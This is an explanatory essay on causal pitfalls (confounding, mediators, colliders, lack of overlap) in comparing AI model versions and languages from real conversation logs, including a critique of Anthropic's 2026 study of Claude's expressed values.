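# Causal pitfalls in comparing AI model versions and languages using real conversations

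## What it means to say that a model version caused a difference

Companies that build conversational AI release new model versions several times a year and want to know how behaviour changes between them. A model version is one released set of model weights, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the evidence comes from prepared test questions, and some comes from logs of real conversations, which developers of popular products have by the million. To study the logs, an analyst usually draws a large sample and has a language model, called the labeller, record each conversation's task, its topic and the values expressed in the replies. The analyst then compares the averages for each model version. An expressed value is a consideration, such as warmth or caution, that the labeller identifies in the model's replies. Using the term implies nothing about the model's inner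 state.

Suppose conversations with model A average 7.0 on a ten-point warmth scale and conversations with model B average 3.0. Model A may be warmer, but users also aren't assigned to models at random, and people who want comfort may prefer A while people who want code prefer B. Suppose 80% of A's conversations are about personal troubles and 20% are about code, and B has the reverse. Conversations about troubles average 8 with A and 7 with B, and those about code average 3 with A and 2 with B. A is then one point warmer on either topic, and the other three points of the gap come from who used each model and for what.

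Those numbers are invented, and real differences are much smaller. In Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations. A modest difference between two groups of users could produce all of a gap that size, or hide one twice as large.

A claim that the model caused a difference compares the conversations users had with those they would have had if they had brought the same requests to the other model. Let Y(A) be the warmth score that a given user's conversation would get with model A, and Y(B) the score it would get with model B. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes, and the causal effect for that user is Y(A) − Y(B). *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) explains that we can observe only the potential outcome for the treatment a person actually had (here, the model), so data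 generally cannot reveal an individual effect. Analysts therefore try to estimate the average effect over a stated population, E[Y(A) − Y(B)].

In the invented logs, A's users averaged 7.0. If they had all used B and got the same results as B's own users with the same tasks, they would have averaged 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0, so the average effect is one point. The matching results are an assumption, and every adjustment for user differences relies on some version of it.

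An average effect can also be zero when individual effects are not. The textbook by Hernán and Robins describes a made-up family of twenty Greek gods in which a heart transplant would kill six, save six and make no difference to the other eight, so its average effect is zero. Similarly, a model that is warmer than its predecessor with anxious users and cooler with brisk ones could show no average difference in warmth.

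Hernán and Robins add a further condition to the definition. "Heart transplant" names a single well-defined treatment only if the outcome doesn't depend on which surgeon operates. The same condition applies to "Opus 4.7", because people use a model version inside a deployed system that also includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, settings and a product interface. If the developer rewrote the system prompt on launch day, comparing logs from before and after the launch compares two deployed systems, and the new weights may have caused little of the difference. The difference can be attributed to the model version only if the rest of the system stayed the same.

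### The order of events in a conversation

Which comparisons are fair depends on what comes before what. Six quantities are enough to describe a conversation, in roughly the order in which they arise:

- **U**, the user's disposition: habits, mood and purposes, most of which no log records.
- **T**, the model, here A or B.
- **X**, the user's first message.
- **R₁, R₂ and so on**, the model's replies.
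- **M**, everything the user writes after the first message.
- **Y**, the measured outcome, for instance the average warmth of the replies.

The user's disposition (U) influences which model (T) they pick and what their first message (X) says. T and X together produce the first reply (R₁). The user reads R₁ and writes another message (M), which depends on U and, through R₁, on T. M then goes into the model and shapes the second reply (R₂), and the cycle repeats. The user's disposition reaches the replies only through what the model receives, which is the text of the conversation plus any saved memories or personal settings.

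There is decent evidence for the most important links. For U, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that people settle early into personal ways of writing to a chatbot and mostly keep them. It also found shifts in response to new model versions. These shifts are a minor reason for caution about X, because a regular user of model A may have learned from that model how to open a conversation.

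Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how a model's replies affect users' later messages. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical first messages. Kireyev compared what users did next in two public collections of chat logs, keeping to somewhat risky requests, where refusals happen. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, users were clearly less likely to write again after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. So in about half of these combinations, the model's first reply influences whether M exists.

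It probably influences the tone of M too. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the sentiment of a chatbot's message predicted the sentiment of the user's next message, with a coefficient of 0.35 after controlling for the user's own previous sentiment. The coefficient from user to chatbot was also 0.35. This is weaker evidence than Kireyev's, because something else in the conversation could push both parties the same way.

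### Confounders, mediators, colliders and adjustment

A covariate is any measured feature of a user or conversation. Adjusting for a covariate means comparing the models among conversations with the same value of that covariate. Whether this helps depends on when the covariate's value is set.

A confounder is something that affects both which model is used and the behaviour measured. For example, someone going through a breakup might pick the model with a reputation for kindness and write about the breakup, a topic that either model would respond to warmly.

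A mediator is a variable through which the model affects the outcome. For example, if Model A's warm first reply encourages the user to confide more, and that leads to an even warmer second reply, then how much the user confides is a mediator. Mediators are one kind of post-treatment variable, meaning any variable that the choice of model can affect.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and those causes become associated once an analyst adjusts for it or selects on it. In the standard example, repeated in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a hospital admits people with either of two unrelated diseases. Among its patients, having one disease makes the other less likely, because anyone without the first must have been admitted for the second. In chat, a user may say thank you because the reply was kind or because the user thanks everybody, so among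 conversations that contain thanks, those with the colder model have a larger share of habitually polite users. The resulting bias can be large. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, works through a regression in which adding a collider produces an estimate of −0.19 when the true effect is 0.20.

The user's later messages M are both a mediator and a collider. The model's earlier replies and the user's disposition cause them, and they shape the model's later replies.

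Analysts can adjust by matching similar conversations, reweighting one log until its mix of tasks resembles the other's, or running a regression. In a regression, the analyst chooses the form of a formula and a computer finds the numbers that bring its results closest to the observed scores. For the invented logs, the formula might set warmth equal to a starting value, plus one amount if the task is personal troubles and another if the model is A. Here a starting value of 2, plus 5 for troubles and 1 for model A, reproduces all four averages, and the 1 is the adjusted difference between the models.

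Residualizing is a closely related method. The analyst predicts each score from the covariates alone, subtracts the prediction, and analyzes the remainder, called the residual. Anthropic's four value axes describe residuals of this kind. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for task, topic and the values that users express.

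The two methods can disagree. Suppose an analyst takes equal numbers of conversations from A and B in the invented logs and predicts warmth from task alone. The prediction is 7.8 for troubles, because most of those conversations are A's at 8 and a few are B's at 7, and 2.2 for code. The residuals then average +0.32 for A and −0.32 for B, a gap of 0.64 when the true difference is 1. The gap is too small because A dominates one task and B the other, so the task averages already include part of the difference between the models. The analyst would get the full point by also subtracting from the model variable whatever task predicts about it, or if both models had the same mix of tasks to begin with.

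Whatever the adjustment method, the analyst must choose which covariates to include. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, sort the cases by their causal diagrams. Adjusting for a common cause of treatment and outcome removes bias. When the analyst wants to measure the total effect of the treatment, adjusting for a mediator blocks part of that effect. They also reject the rule of thumb that adjusting for a post-treatment variable is always harmful. If model A takes longer to generate its replies, and neither the user nor the labeller reacts to the delay, adjusting for the delay loses some precision but introduces no bias.

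### Three different effects

"The whole effect" is only one of the things an analyst might be after.

The total effect, E[Y(A) − Y(B)] as defined above, is the difference made by changing the model and letting everything else follow, including what users write in response. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call it a policy effect, meaning the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another. They study outcomes such as a person's attitudes after the conversation and leave aside features of the conversation itself, such as warmth, but the same definition applies to those features. Someone studying users' experience wants the total effect, because if model A leads people to confide and then comforts them at length, that is part of what using A is like.

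The direct effect, E[Y(A, m) − Y(B, m)], is the difference made by changing the model while a named mediator, here M, stays fixed at m, a particular set of later messages that both models receive. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect varies with how likely the women in the study were to become pregnant. Its direct effect is a more stable biological property. Someone tracing a behaviour back to training choices has a similar reason to want the direct effect, because training changed the model but not the users, and the total effect combines the model's reactions with the users'.

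To measure the effect on a single reply, the analyst gives both models the same prefix, which is a conversation up to and including a chosen user message, and compares their next replies. This corresponds to what Fresh and Shin call a message effect with the history held fixed. It is narrower than the direct effect because the earlier replies are also identical. In the direct effect, both models answer the same script of user messages, but each sees its own earlier replies, so warmth in those replies can carry over into later ones.

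The single-reply effect suits pre-release testing, since there are no user reactions to observe before launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a test, and the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, explains the procedure of taking prefixes from recent real traffic and generating the next reply with the unreleased model. Anthropic mentions all three purposes for its value profiles (users' experience, training decisions and pre-release checks), and they do not all require the same estimate.

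*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people used an image generator to try to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. Each person was randomly assigned to the older DALL-E 2 or one of two set-ups of the newer DALL-E 3, and results were scored by their similarity to the target. People with DALL-E 3, in the set-up meant to pass their prompts on unaltered, scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, which is the total effect. Rerunning the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 raised similarity by 0.0084, about half of the total. The rest came from the users, who wrote longer and more descriptive prompts once they saw what the newer model could do.

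The 0.0084 is what Pearl calls a natural direct effect, with the mediator held at the value it would have had under the old treatment. Pearl notes that this usually cannot be estimated with patients, because the same people would have to go through both treatments. Stored prompts avoid this problem because anyone can run a second model on them.

The size of a direct effect can depend on the value at which the mediator is held fixed. Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2. The gain over the old prompts was 0.0020, which is within the margin of error. Subtracting that gain from the total effect of 0.0164 leaves a direct effect of 0.0144 for the newer model with the new prompts, compared with 0.0084 with the old ones. Analysts who report a direct effect therefore have to say which user messages they held fixed.

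### When the same covariate is right and wrong

An analysis can fairly adjust for the task in the first message under all three targets, provided the model did not influence that task. Whether to adjust for the warmth of the user's second message is harder to decide.

An estimate of the total effect should not adjust for the tone of the user's response to the model. Adjusting for it removes the part of the effect that runs through the user's reaction. It also makes the two groups of users differ, even if they were randomly assigned to models. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the second problem with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout, in which the analyst adjusts for political interest measured after the class. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are the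 hardest to interest, and they are disproportionately poor. Students who are uninterested without having taken it are more typical. Comparing these two groups may make the class appear to reduce voting. Similarly, users who write coldly after a warm reply from A are probably more guarded than users who write coldly after a cool reply from B.

Estimating the direct effect requires holding the second message fixed, but a warmth label records only one feature of that message. Guarded users also differ in what they disclose and how much they write, and the next reply depends on all of these. Montgomery and colleagues warn against reading a regression coefficient as a direct effect just because the regression includes the mediator. The analyst must also adjust for the common causes of the mediator and the outcome, including U, which is mostly unrecorded.

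When measuring the effect on a single reply, whether to hold the user's second message fixed depends on which reply is the outcome. If it is the second reply, the user's second message is part of the prefix, and both models must receive it word for word. If it is the first reply, the second message comes after the outcome and is partly a result of it. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a consequence of the outcome generally biases the estimate, except when the treatment has no effect at all. A single label that covers everything the user wrote, X and M together, is therefore part confounder and part consequence of the model. An analyst who wants the total effect cannot use that label to adjust for the confounder without also adjusting for the consequence.

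## How Anthropic compared Claude's values across models and languages

Anthropic's July 2026 study compares the values Claude expresses across three model versions and 20 languages, adjusting for the values users express. If the labels for user values cover messages sent after Claude's first reply, this adjustment could mix a confounder, the values users brought to the conversation, with a consequence, the values they expressed in response to Claude.

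### From conversations to labels

Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising whether to take a new job. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample drew equally on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and equally on the 20 most common languages on the service, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 pairs of model and language.

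Equal sampling gives every model the same mix of languages, so the mix can't confound comparisons between models. If Hindi speakers favoured Sonnet 4.6, and Claude is warmer in Hindi, a simple random sample would make Sonnet look warmer than it is. But the sampling doesn't balance users in other ways, and people who write to Opus 4.7 in Hindi may want different things from people who write to Sonnet 4.6 in Hindi. The averages also don't describe Claude's typical user, because the twentieth most common language counts for as much as the most common one.

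The list of values came from an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The 2026 team grouped those with similar meanings by hand to get 339. Claude then read each conversation and marked each value as present or absent. It marked the user's values the same way and recorded the task and topic. The Decoder reports that the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. If Sonnet 4.6 recognizes warmth more readily in its own style of writing, some of its apparent warmth comes from the labelling.

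A present-or-absent mark also doesn't record how often or when a value appears. One kind sentence in a thirty-message conversation can get the same mark for warmth as kindness throughout, and the mark doesn't show whether the kindness came before or after the user opened up.

### From 339 values to four axes

Each conversation is now a row of 339 marks. Many of the marks are correlated. For example, replies that the labeller marks as warm are often also marked as encouraging, and less often as rigorous. Dimensionality reduction uses these patterns to replace hundreds of columns with a few weighted sums. On a simplified axis, warmth and encouragement might each have a weight of +1, and rigor and accuracy a weight of −1. A conversation with warmth, encouragement and accuracy would then score +1, and one with only rigor and accuracy would score −2. In the usual versions of the technique, a computer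 picks the weights so that a few sums account for as much of the variation between conversations as possible.

Anthropic arrived at four axes:

- **Deference vs. Caution** sets accommodation and respect for the user's preferences against responsible guidance and harm reduction.
- **Warmth vs. Rigor** sets positive framing and encouragement against accuracy and transparency.
- **Depth vs. Brevity** sets nuance and critical thinking against brevity and compliance.
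- **Candor vs. Execution** sets honesty and intellectual humility against optimization and a focus on results.

The two ends of each of the four axes aren't always opposites. According to The Decoder, deferential conversations usually showed less caution, and warm ones less rigor. But a single conversation could contain both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. The axes also overlap. Accommodation is among the strongest contributors to both deference and brevity, and transparency to both rigor and candor. If a new model accommodates its users less often and nothing else changes, its position will shift on two axes.

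Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture about 1.2% (4 divided by 339), so 15% is well above chance. But the axes don't capture the other 85%, so two models with identical positions on all four could still differ in many individual values.

### Where the models fall

A model's position on an axis is the average over all its conversations, in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample.

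| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigor | about 0.07 rigor |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

The 0.07 for Opus 4.7 is deduced from the other two positions, since with samples of equal size the three positions on each axis must add up to zero, apart from rounding. The figure is a little odd, because Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as leaning the most towards rigor, but 0.07 puts it slightly behind Opus 4.6.

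Because the positions are relative, a model's "lean" depends on which other models are included, so the gaps between models are safer to interpret than the positions. Opus 4.6 leans towards deference in the table mainly because Opus 4.7 pulls the average towards caution. If the study had covered only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, their midpoint would be about 0.115 towards deference, and Opus 4.6 would lean slightly towards caution.

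The largest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Differences between the three models account for around 3% of the variation on that axis. Anthropic likewise calls the differences small relative to the variation across conversations.

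Sampling noise is too small to explain these differences. Each model has about 103,000 conversations, which gives its average a standard error of about 0.003 if the conversations are independent. Repeat users would make the true standard error somewhat larger, but still far too small to matter for a gap of 0.38. The serious doubts are about bias, which a larger sample wouldn't reduce.

The labeller also wrote a short description of how Claude expressed each value it found, and Anthropic grouped these descriptions by behaviour to make the positions more concrete. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort without judgment. Opus 4.7 more often pushed back on false assumptions, warned of risks without being asked and admitted its own errors. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point and stay within the scope of the request.

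Anthropic notes that these profiles match earlier impressions of the models. Claude.ai users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm in its launch post. The company takes the match as a sign that the method captures real differences in how the models behave. The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are more independent, but they are better evidence that the labels are accurate than that the models themselves cause the differences. People form impressions of a model from their own conversations with it, so if Opus 4.7 attracts riskier questions, both its users and the labeller will see more warnings.

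### Where the languages fall

Anthropic repeated the calculation for each language. The languages differ most on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, through polite phrasing, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas. It leans most towards rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenges assumptions and asks for evidence. It leans towards candor in Dutch, where it admits its errors, and towards execution in Indonesian.

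Claude leans towards caution, rigor, depth and candor in English and towards deference, warmth, brevity and execution in Arabic, which puts the two languages on opposite sides of all four axes. The models differ most on the axis between deference and caution, but languages differ less on that axis than on the one between warmth and rigor. The differences between languages therefore don't simply repeat the pattern that separates Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.7.

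### What the controls were for

Anthropic says it controlled for task, topic and user-expressed values so that the results would reflect Claude "rather than differences in what users were asking about or how they asked". This invites a causal reading. If the controls removed everything the users contributed, any remaining difference must come from the model or from how it handles the language.

*One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), a newsletter post by hilaryan, a product manager who works on multilingual AI, says that because of the controls, the findings "cannot be explained away by people in different languages simply asking different things". Anthropic comes close to the same reading when it says that Claude leans differently across languages given the same kind of request. Its example describes what would happen if only the language changed: a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each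 show Claude an identical business plan, and its feedback leaves them with different impressions of how good the plan is.

The causal reading depends on the labels capturing every relevant difference between the groups of users. Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that they do when it suggests that a user's age, profession or region may also shape the values Claude expresses, through explicit cues or through subtler differences in topic, tone and style. Suppose lawyers prefer Opus 4.7 and write in a guarded tone that makes any model more careful. A task label such as "feedback on a draft" would not capture that tone, so its effect would be wrongly attributed to Opus 4.7.

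The reading also holds only if the model did not influence the labels. "How they asked" suggests the opening request, which comes before any reply. But the labeller marked Claude's values once per conversation, and Anthropic says it followed the same process for the user's values, which suggests that the labeller considered everything the user wrote. The article's main text doesn't specify which part of the transcript each label was based on, and it refers readers to an appendix for the details of the method.

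The calculation behind "controlled" is also missing from the main text, and it affects the size of the results. If Anthropic analyzed residuals and the models had different mixes of tasks, the 0.38 difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could be an underestimate even with perfect labels, as happened with the invented logs.

Anthropic thinks character training is probably one of several causes of the differences in values between Claude models, and hopes to eventually trace those differences to particular training decisions. It doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the differences between languages. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, or some languages' data may contain more professional writing, which may carry different values. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, and Anthropic isn't sure how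 much of the variation is desirable. It also hasn't measured how the differences affect users.

One of the study's proposed next steps is to deliberately change the character training or the system prompt and see whether the value profile changes as expected. This would give stronger evidence about causes, but the users before and after the change would still have to be comparable.

### The 2025 study behind the list of values

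For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that a filter classed as subjective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each one, and human reviewers judged the lists accurate 98.8% of the time.

The labeller could infer Claude's values from what a reply did, such as introducing a new consideration or redirecting a request, but it recorded only the values that users stated outright, to protect their privacy. For example, a user planning a family reunion who writes that they want to strengthen family bonds gets the label "family bonds". If the same user mentions that one venue is cheaper, the labeller does not infer a concern for relatives with less money.

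As a result, the labeller found at least one value of Claude's in 98.6% of conversations but a user's value in only 45.1%. Labels for a separate question in the same study, about how Claude responded to the user's values, implied that 64.3% of conversations contained such values. What counts as a user-expressed value evidently depends a good deal on the wording of the instructions. An analyst who adjusted for the stricter label would treat more than half of the conversations as if their users had the same attitudes.

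Huang and colleagues also found that when a user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time when it supported the user, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Claude could be echoing the user, or the user could be picking up a theme from Claude. They acknowledge that their method doesn't capture which came first. They often assume that Claude's values depend more on the user's than the reverse, because the user speaks first and Claude is there to help. That assumption is reasonable for the opening message but weaker by the fifth, because there is evidence that a chatbot's tone also predicts the user's next message.

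The 2025 paper also compares two model versions, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues report that the main results, which come mostly from 3.5 Sonnet, are very similar to those for 3.7 Sonnet. The models could still behave differently, since a change in users can cancel out a change in behaviour.

Comparing two models within the same task can help, but only if the task category means the same thing for both. It may not when the categories are derived from the data. In Anthropic Insights, an analysis tool that Anthropic has described, Claude answers researchers' questions about each conversation, and the tool clusters similar answers to open-ended questions. An analyst who clusters each model's conversations separately must then match the clusters across models, perhaps by name.

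Suppose both sets of clusters include one called "creative writing". Model A's cluster is 70% fiction and 30% advertising copy, and model B's is the reverse. The models behave identically, expressing warmth in 60% of fiction conversations and 20% of advertising ones. The matched clusters would show warmth in 48% of A's conversations and 32% of B's, a gap of 16 percentage points due entirely to the different mixes. Clustering both models' conversations together gives each category a single definition, but the mix within a category could still differ between models, so the analyst would still need to separate fiction from advertising.

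## Differences that exist before the model replies

Two models' users can differ in what kind of writing they ask for, which subscriptions they have, what they have heard about the models, and whether they recently had a bad experience with one of them. These differences exist before the model's first reply and can confound the comparison.

### How people end up on a particular model

A person's subscription plan limits which models they can choose. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, a guide from the months when Opus 4.6 was current, lists Haiku and Sonnet for free accounts and Opus only for paid ones. If that rule still applied in May 2026, every Opus conversation in the values study came from a paying customer, while the Sonnet 4.6 conversations came from both paying and free users. People who pay probably use Claude more for work, and a work request tends to get a businesslike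 reply from any model.

Default settings affect who uses which model. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it made the model the default on the Free and Pro plans, so Sonnet's users include everyone on those plans who never switched models. Many people keep the default. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and most users kept the new setting even after the company added notices explaining how to change it. If people who keep the defaults also write short, casual messages, the default model will look more casual.

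Price matters most to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) and pay by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. A million tokens of output cost $15 with Sonnet 4.6 and $25 with Opus 4.7. Developers therefore have more reason to ask Opus for short answers, which a labeller could record as brevity on the model's part. Subscribers pay a flat fee but face usage limits, which Opus uses up fastest. Anthropic lets subscribers on some plans use up to half of their weekly limit on the newer Fable models, after which they pay extra or switch to another model. That other model then receives many conversations from heavy users in the middle of demanding projects.

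People also match the model to the difficulty of the task. In *Learning curves*, a report on Claude usage in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 51% of their conversations overall, 55% of those about computing and 45% of those about education. For every $10 increase in the typical hourly wage for a task, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 on the API. Harder tasks require a model to weigh options and admit doubt more often, so whichever model gets them will seem more inclined towards depth and candor.

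Reputation complicates comparisons because people may choose a model for the trait that the analyst is measuring. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, some of them deeply attached to it. One wrote that other models merely said "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it". Someone who opens a conversation with that much affection will get a warmer reply than average from almost any chatbot, but an analyst comparing logs would attribute the extra warmth to GPT-4o.

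A model version's release date affects which seasonal questions it receives. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, the day after the deadline for US tax returns. In its June report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions ran at about eight times their May average on April 14 and 15 and dropped sharply on the 16th. If an analyst compared the two weeks before the launch with the two weeks after it, nearly all the last-minute tax questions would be in the Opus 4.6 sample.

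The values study avoids that problem by sampling all three models in the same two weeks of May. But Opus 4.7 had been out for at least two weeks by then, so people still using Opus 4.6 were probably either choosing it over 4.7 or continuing an old conversation. If some had switched back because 4.7 hedged too much, Opus 4.6 would have had a disproportionate number of users who wanted quick, accommodating answers.

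### What equal sampling leaves unbalanced

According to the June report, Opus handled 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. That figure presumably includes free accounts, which would explain why it is so far below 51%. In the values study, two-thirds of the conversations were with Opus, because Anthropic drew equal numbers from three models and two of them were Opus versions. Drawing more conversations from Opus makes estimates about its users more precise, but it doesn't make those users more like Sonnet's.

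Let p_A(g) be the share of model A's conversations that come from users of kind g, and m_A(g) their average score. Model A's overall average is then the sum of p_A(g) × m_A(g) over all kinds of user, and the gap between the models splits into two parts:

gap = Σ p_A(g) × [m_A(g) − m_B(g)] + Σ [p_A(g) − p_B(g)] × m_B(g)

The first sum is the difference between the models on the same kinds of user, and the second is the difference that comes from their different mixes of users. Neither sum includes the number of conversations.

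Computing tasks make up about 35% of Claude.ai conversations. If that also holds among paying users, the usage shares above imply that computing accounts for about 38% of their Opus conversations and 32% of the rest. If computing conversations score half a standard deviation higher on rigor with any model, this difference in mix would add about 0.03 to the gap between models. The measured gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 is 0.27. Because the effect is small and Anthropic controlled for task, the broad mix of occupations is not a serious worry.

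The subscription plan is more troubling, because the mix of plans could differ greatly between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and plan isn't among the three things Anthropic says it controlled for. Suppose 70% of the Sonnet conversations came from free users and none of the Opus ones did. Free users' conversations would then need to score only 0.27 standard deviations higher on deference, after the controls, to produce half of the 0.38 gap between the models.

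Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are available on the same plans at the same price, yet they differ by 0.33 on the axis between deference and caution. The difference between free and paying users therefore can't explain most of the gap between Opus 4.7 and the other models on that axis. On warmth and rigor, the two Opus versions are close together and Sonnet 4.6 stands apart. A difference between free and paying users would produce the same split, so the finding about Sonnet's warmth is less secure than the one about Opus 4.7's position on deference and caution.

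### When there is nobody to compare

An analyst could try to fix this by adjusting for plan, but adjustment requires overlap (also called positivity): every kind of user in the population under study must have some chance of using each model. If free users can't use Opus, there are no Opus conversations from free users to weight or match.

Suppose that 60% of users are free and average 6 with Sonnet on the 1-to-10 warmth scale. Among the other 40%, who pay, careful adjustment shows that Opus is one point cooler than Sonnet. If everyone moved from Sonnet to Opus, free users' scores could fall by as much as 5 points or rise by as much as 4. The average effect for everyone therefore lies somewhere between 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−1) = −3.4 and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = +2.0, so we can't tell from the logs whether average warmth would rise or fall.

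A regression that assumes the effect is the same for free and paying users would still return a single number, −1. That may be a sensible guess for free users, but it comes from the assumption and not from their conversations. Estimating the effect only among paying users, who have access to both models, is safer.

Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If one in a thousand users of a certain kind picks GPT-4o, an analyst who reweights the logs to represent everyone of that kind has to count each of those conversations a thousand times, so the result depends on a few unusual people. Overlap can also disappear over time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), so analysts can't use later ChatGPT logs to compare it with a newer model in the same week. Administrators at companies with Enterprise plans have been able to control which models their staff use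 since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). If a company allows only one model, its staff's conversations can't be used to compare models.

### Choices and habits with a history

A user's choice of model often depends on how a model behaved earlier. Anthropic's guide, for example, recommends Opus for problems that the user has already tried with Sonnet and where Sonnet "struggled". People who follow this advice bring Opus problems on which Sonnet has failed.

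Suppose two models behave identically, admitting their limits in 10% of conversations about easy problems and 50% of those about hard ones. A thousand people take a problem to Sonnet, and 200 of the problems are hard. Sonnet admits its limits in 80 + 100 = 180 conversations, or 18%. Half of the people with hard problems then start again with Opus, which admits its limits in 50% of its conversations. The two rates differ by 32 percentage points even though the models behave identically. Comparing only conversations with the same task label, such as "tax advice", wouldn't remove the gap, since easy and hard problems can share a label.

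*One Is Not Enough* (2026) reports interviews in which some people stayed with a model after a poor answer, instead of switching, because it already had their context or because they blamed their own instructions. One preferred to "grill the model until it passes the criteria". So some of Sonnet's failures also remain in its own data, as long conversations with repeated attempts.

Some users switch models partway through a conversation, so the new model responds to a history that includes the old one's replies. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect of such switches on answers to questions about a passage of text. The second model sometimes stuck with the first model's answers instead of going back to the passage. Scores fell by about 0.04 when DeepSeek-v3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano, rose by about 0.04 when GPT-5-nano took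 over from Gemini 3, and barely changed when one GPT-5 variant replaced another. An analyst who labels such a conversation as the second model's will attribute some of the first model's behaviour to the second.

Whether to adjust for an earlier bad answer depends on the question. If the analyst wants to know how the model affects this conversation, the bad answer is an ordinary confounder, because it came before the conversation and influenced the choice of model. If the analyst wants to know the effect of using Sonnet rather than Opus for a whole month, a bad answer Sonnet gave during that month is part of the effect, and adjusting for it removes that part.

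The same reasoning applies to users' habits. Zhu and colleagues found that people who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. They interpret this as early sessions shaping later ones, and they fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each user to rule out the possibility that some people are simply polite. But the statistical model can't easily separate the two explanations, because whether someone said "please" early on is also fixed for each user. Which explanation is right matters little for comparing AI model versions, because users bring the habit with them either way, and an AI model may well answer a polite request more warmly.

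A new model can disrupt these habits. When 246 users in the same data moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a beginner's. Comparing logs from the first days after a launch with the older model's logs may therefore mean comparing people who are trying things out with people who have settled into a routine.

Such learning can happen entirely on the user's side. The image generators that Jahani and colleagues tested had no memory of earlier prompts, so only the users could learn from one attempt to the next. If people using the newer model had later switched to the older one, they might have kept writing longer prompts.

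Chatbots increasingly have a memory, which can also carry behaviour over from one model to the next. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model handle the first part of a series of linked tasks, such as shopping for compatible items, then passed its history to another model that handled the rest. They placed the second model's behaviour on a scale where 0 is how it behaves with its own history and 1 is how the first model behaves. On many features, such as how often the model mentioned the budget or checked its work, the second model moved a good part of the way towards 1. Passing on summaries instead of the full history reduced the shift. A large model completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks after inheriting a small model's full history, and 29.9% after inheriting summaries.

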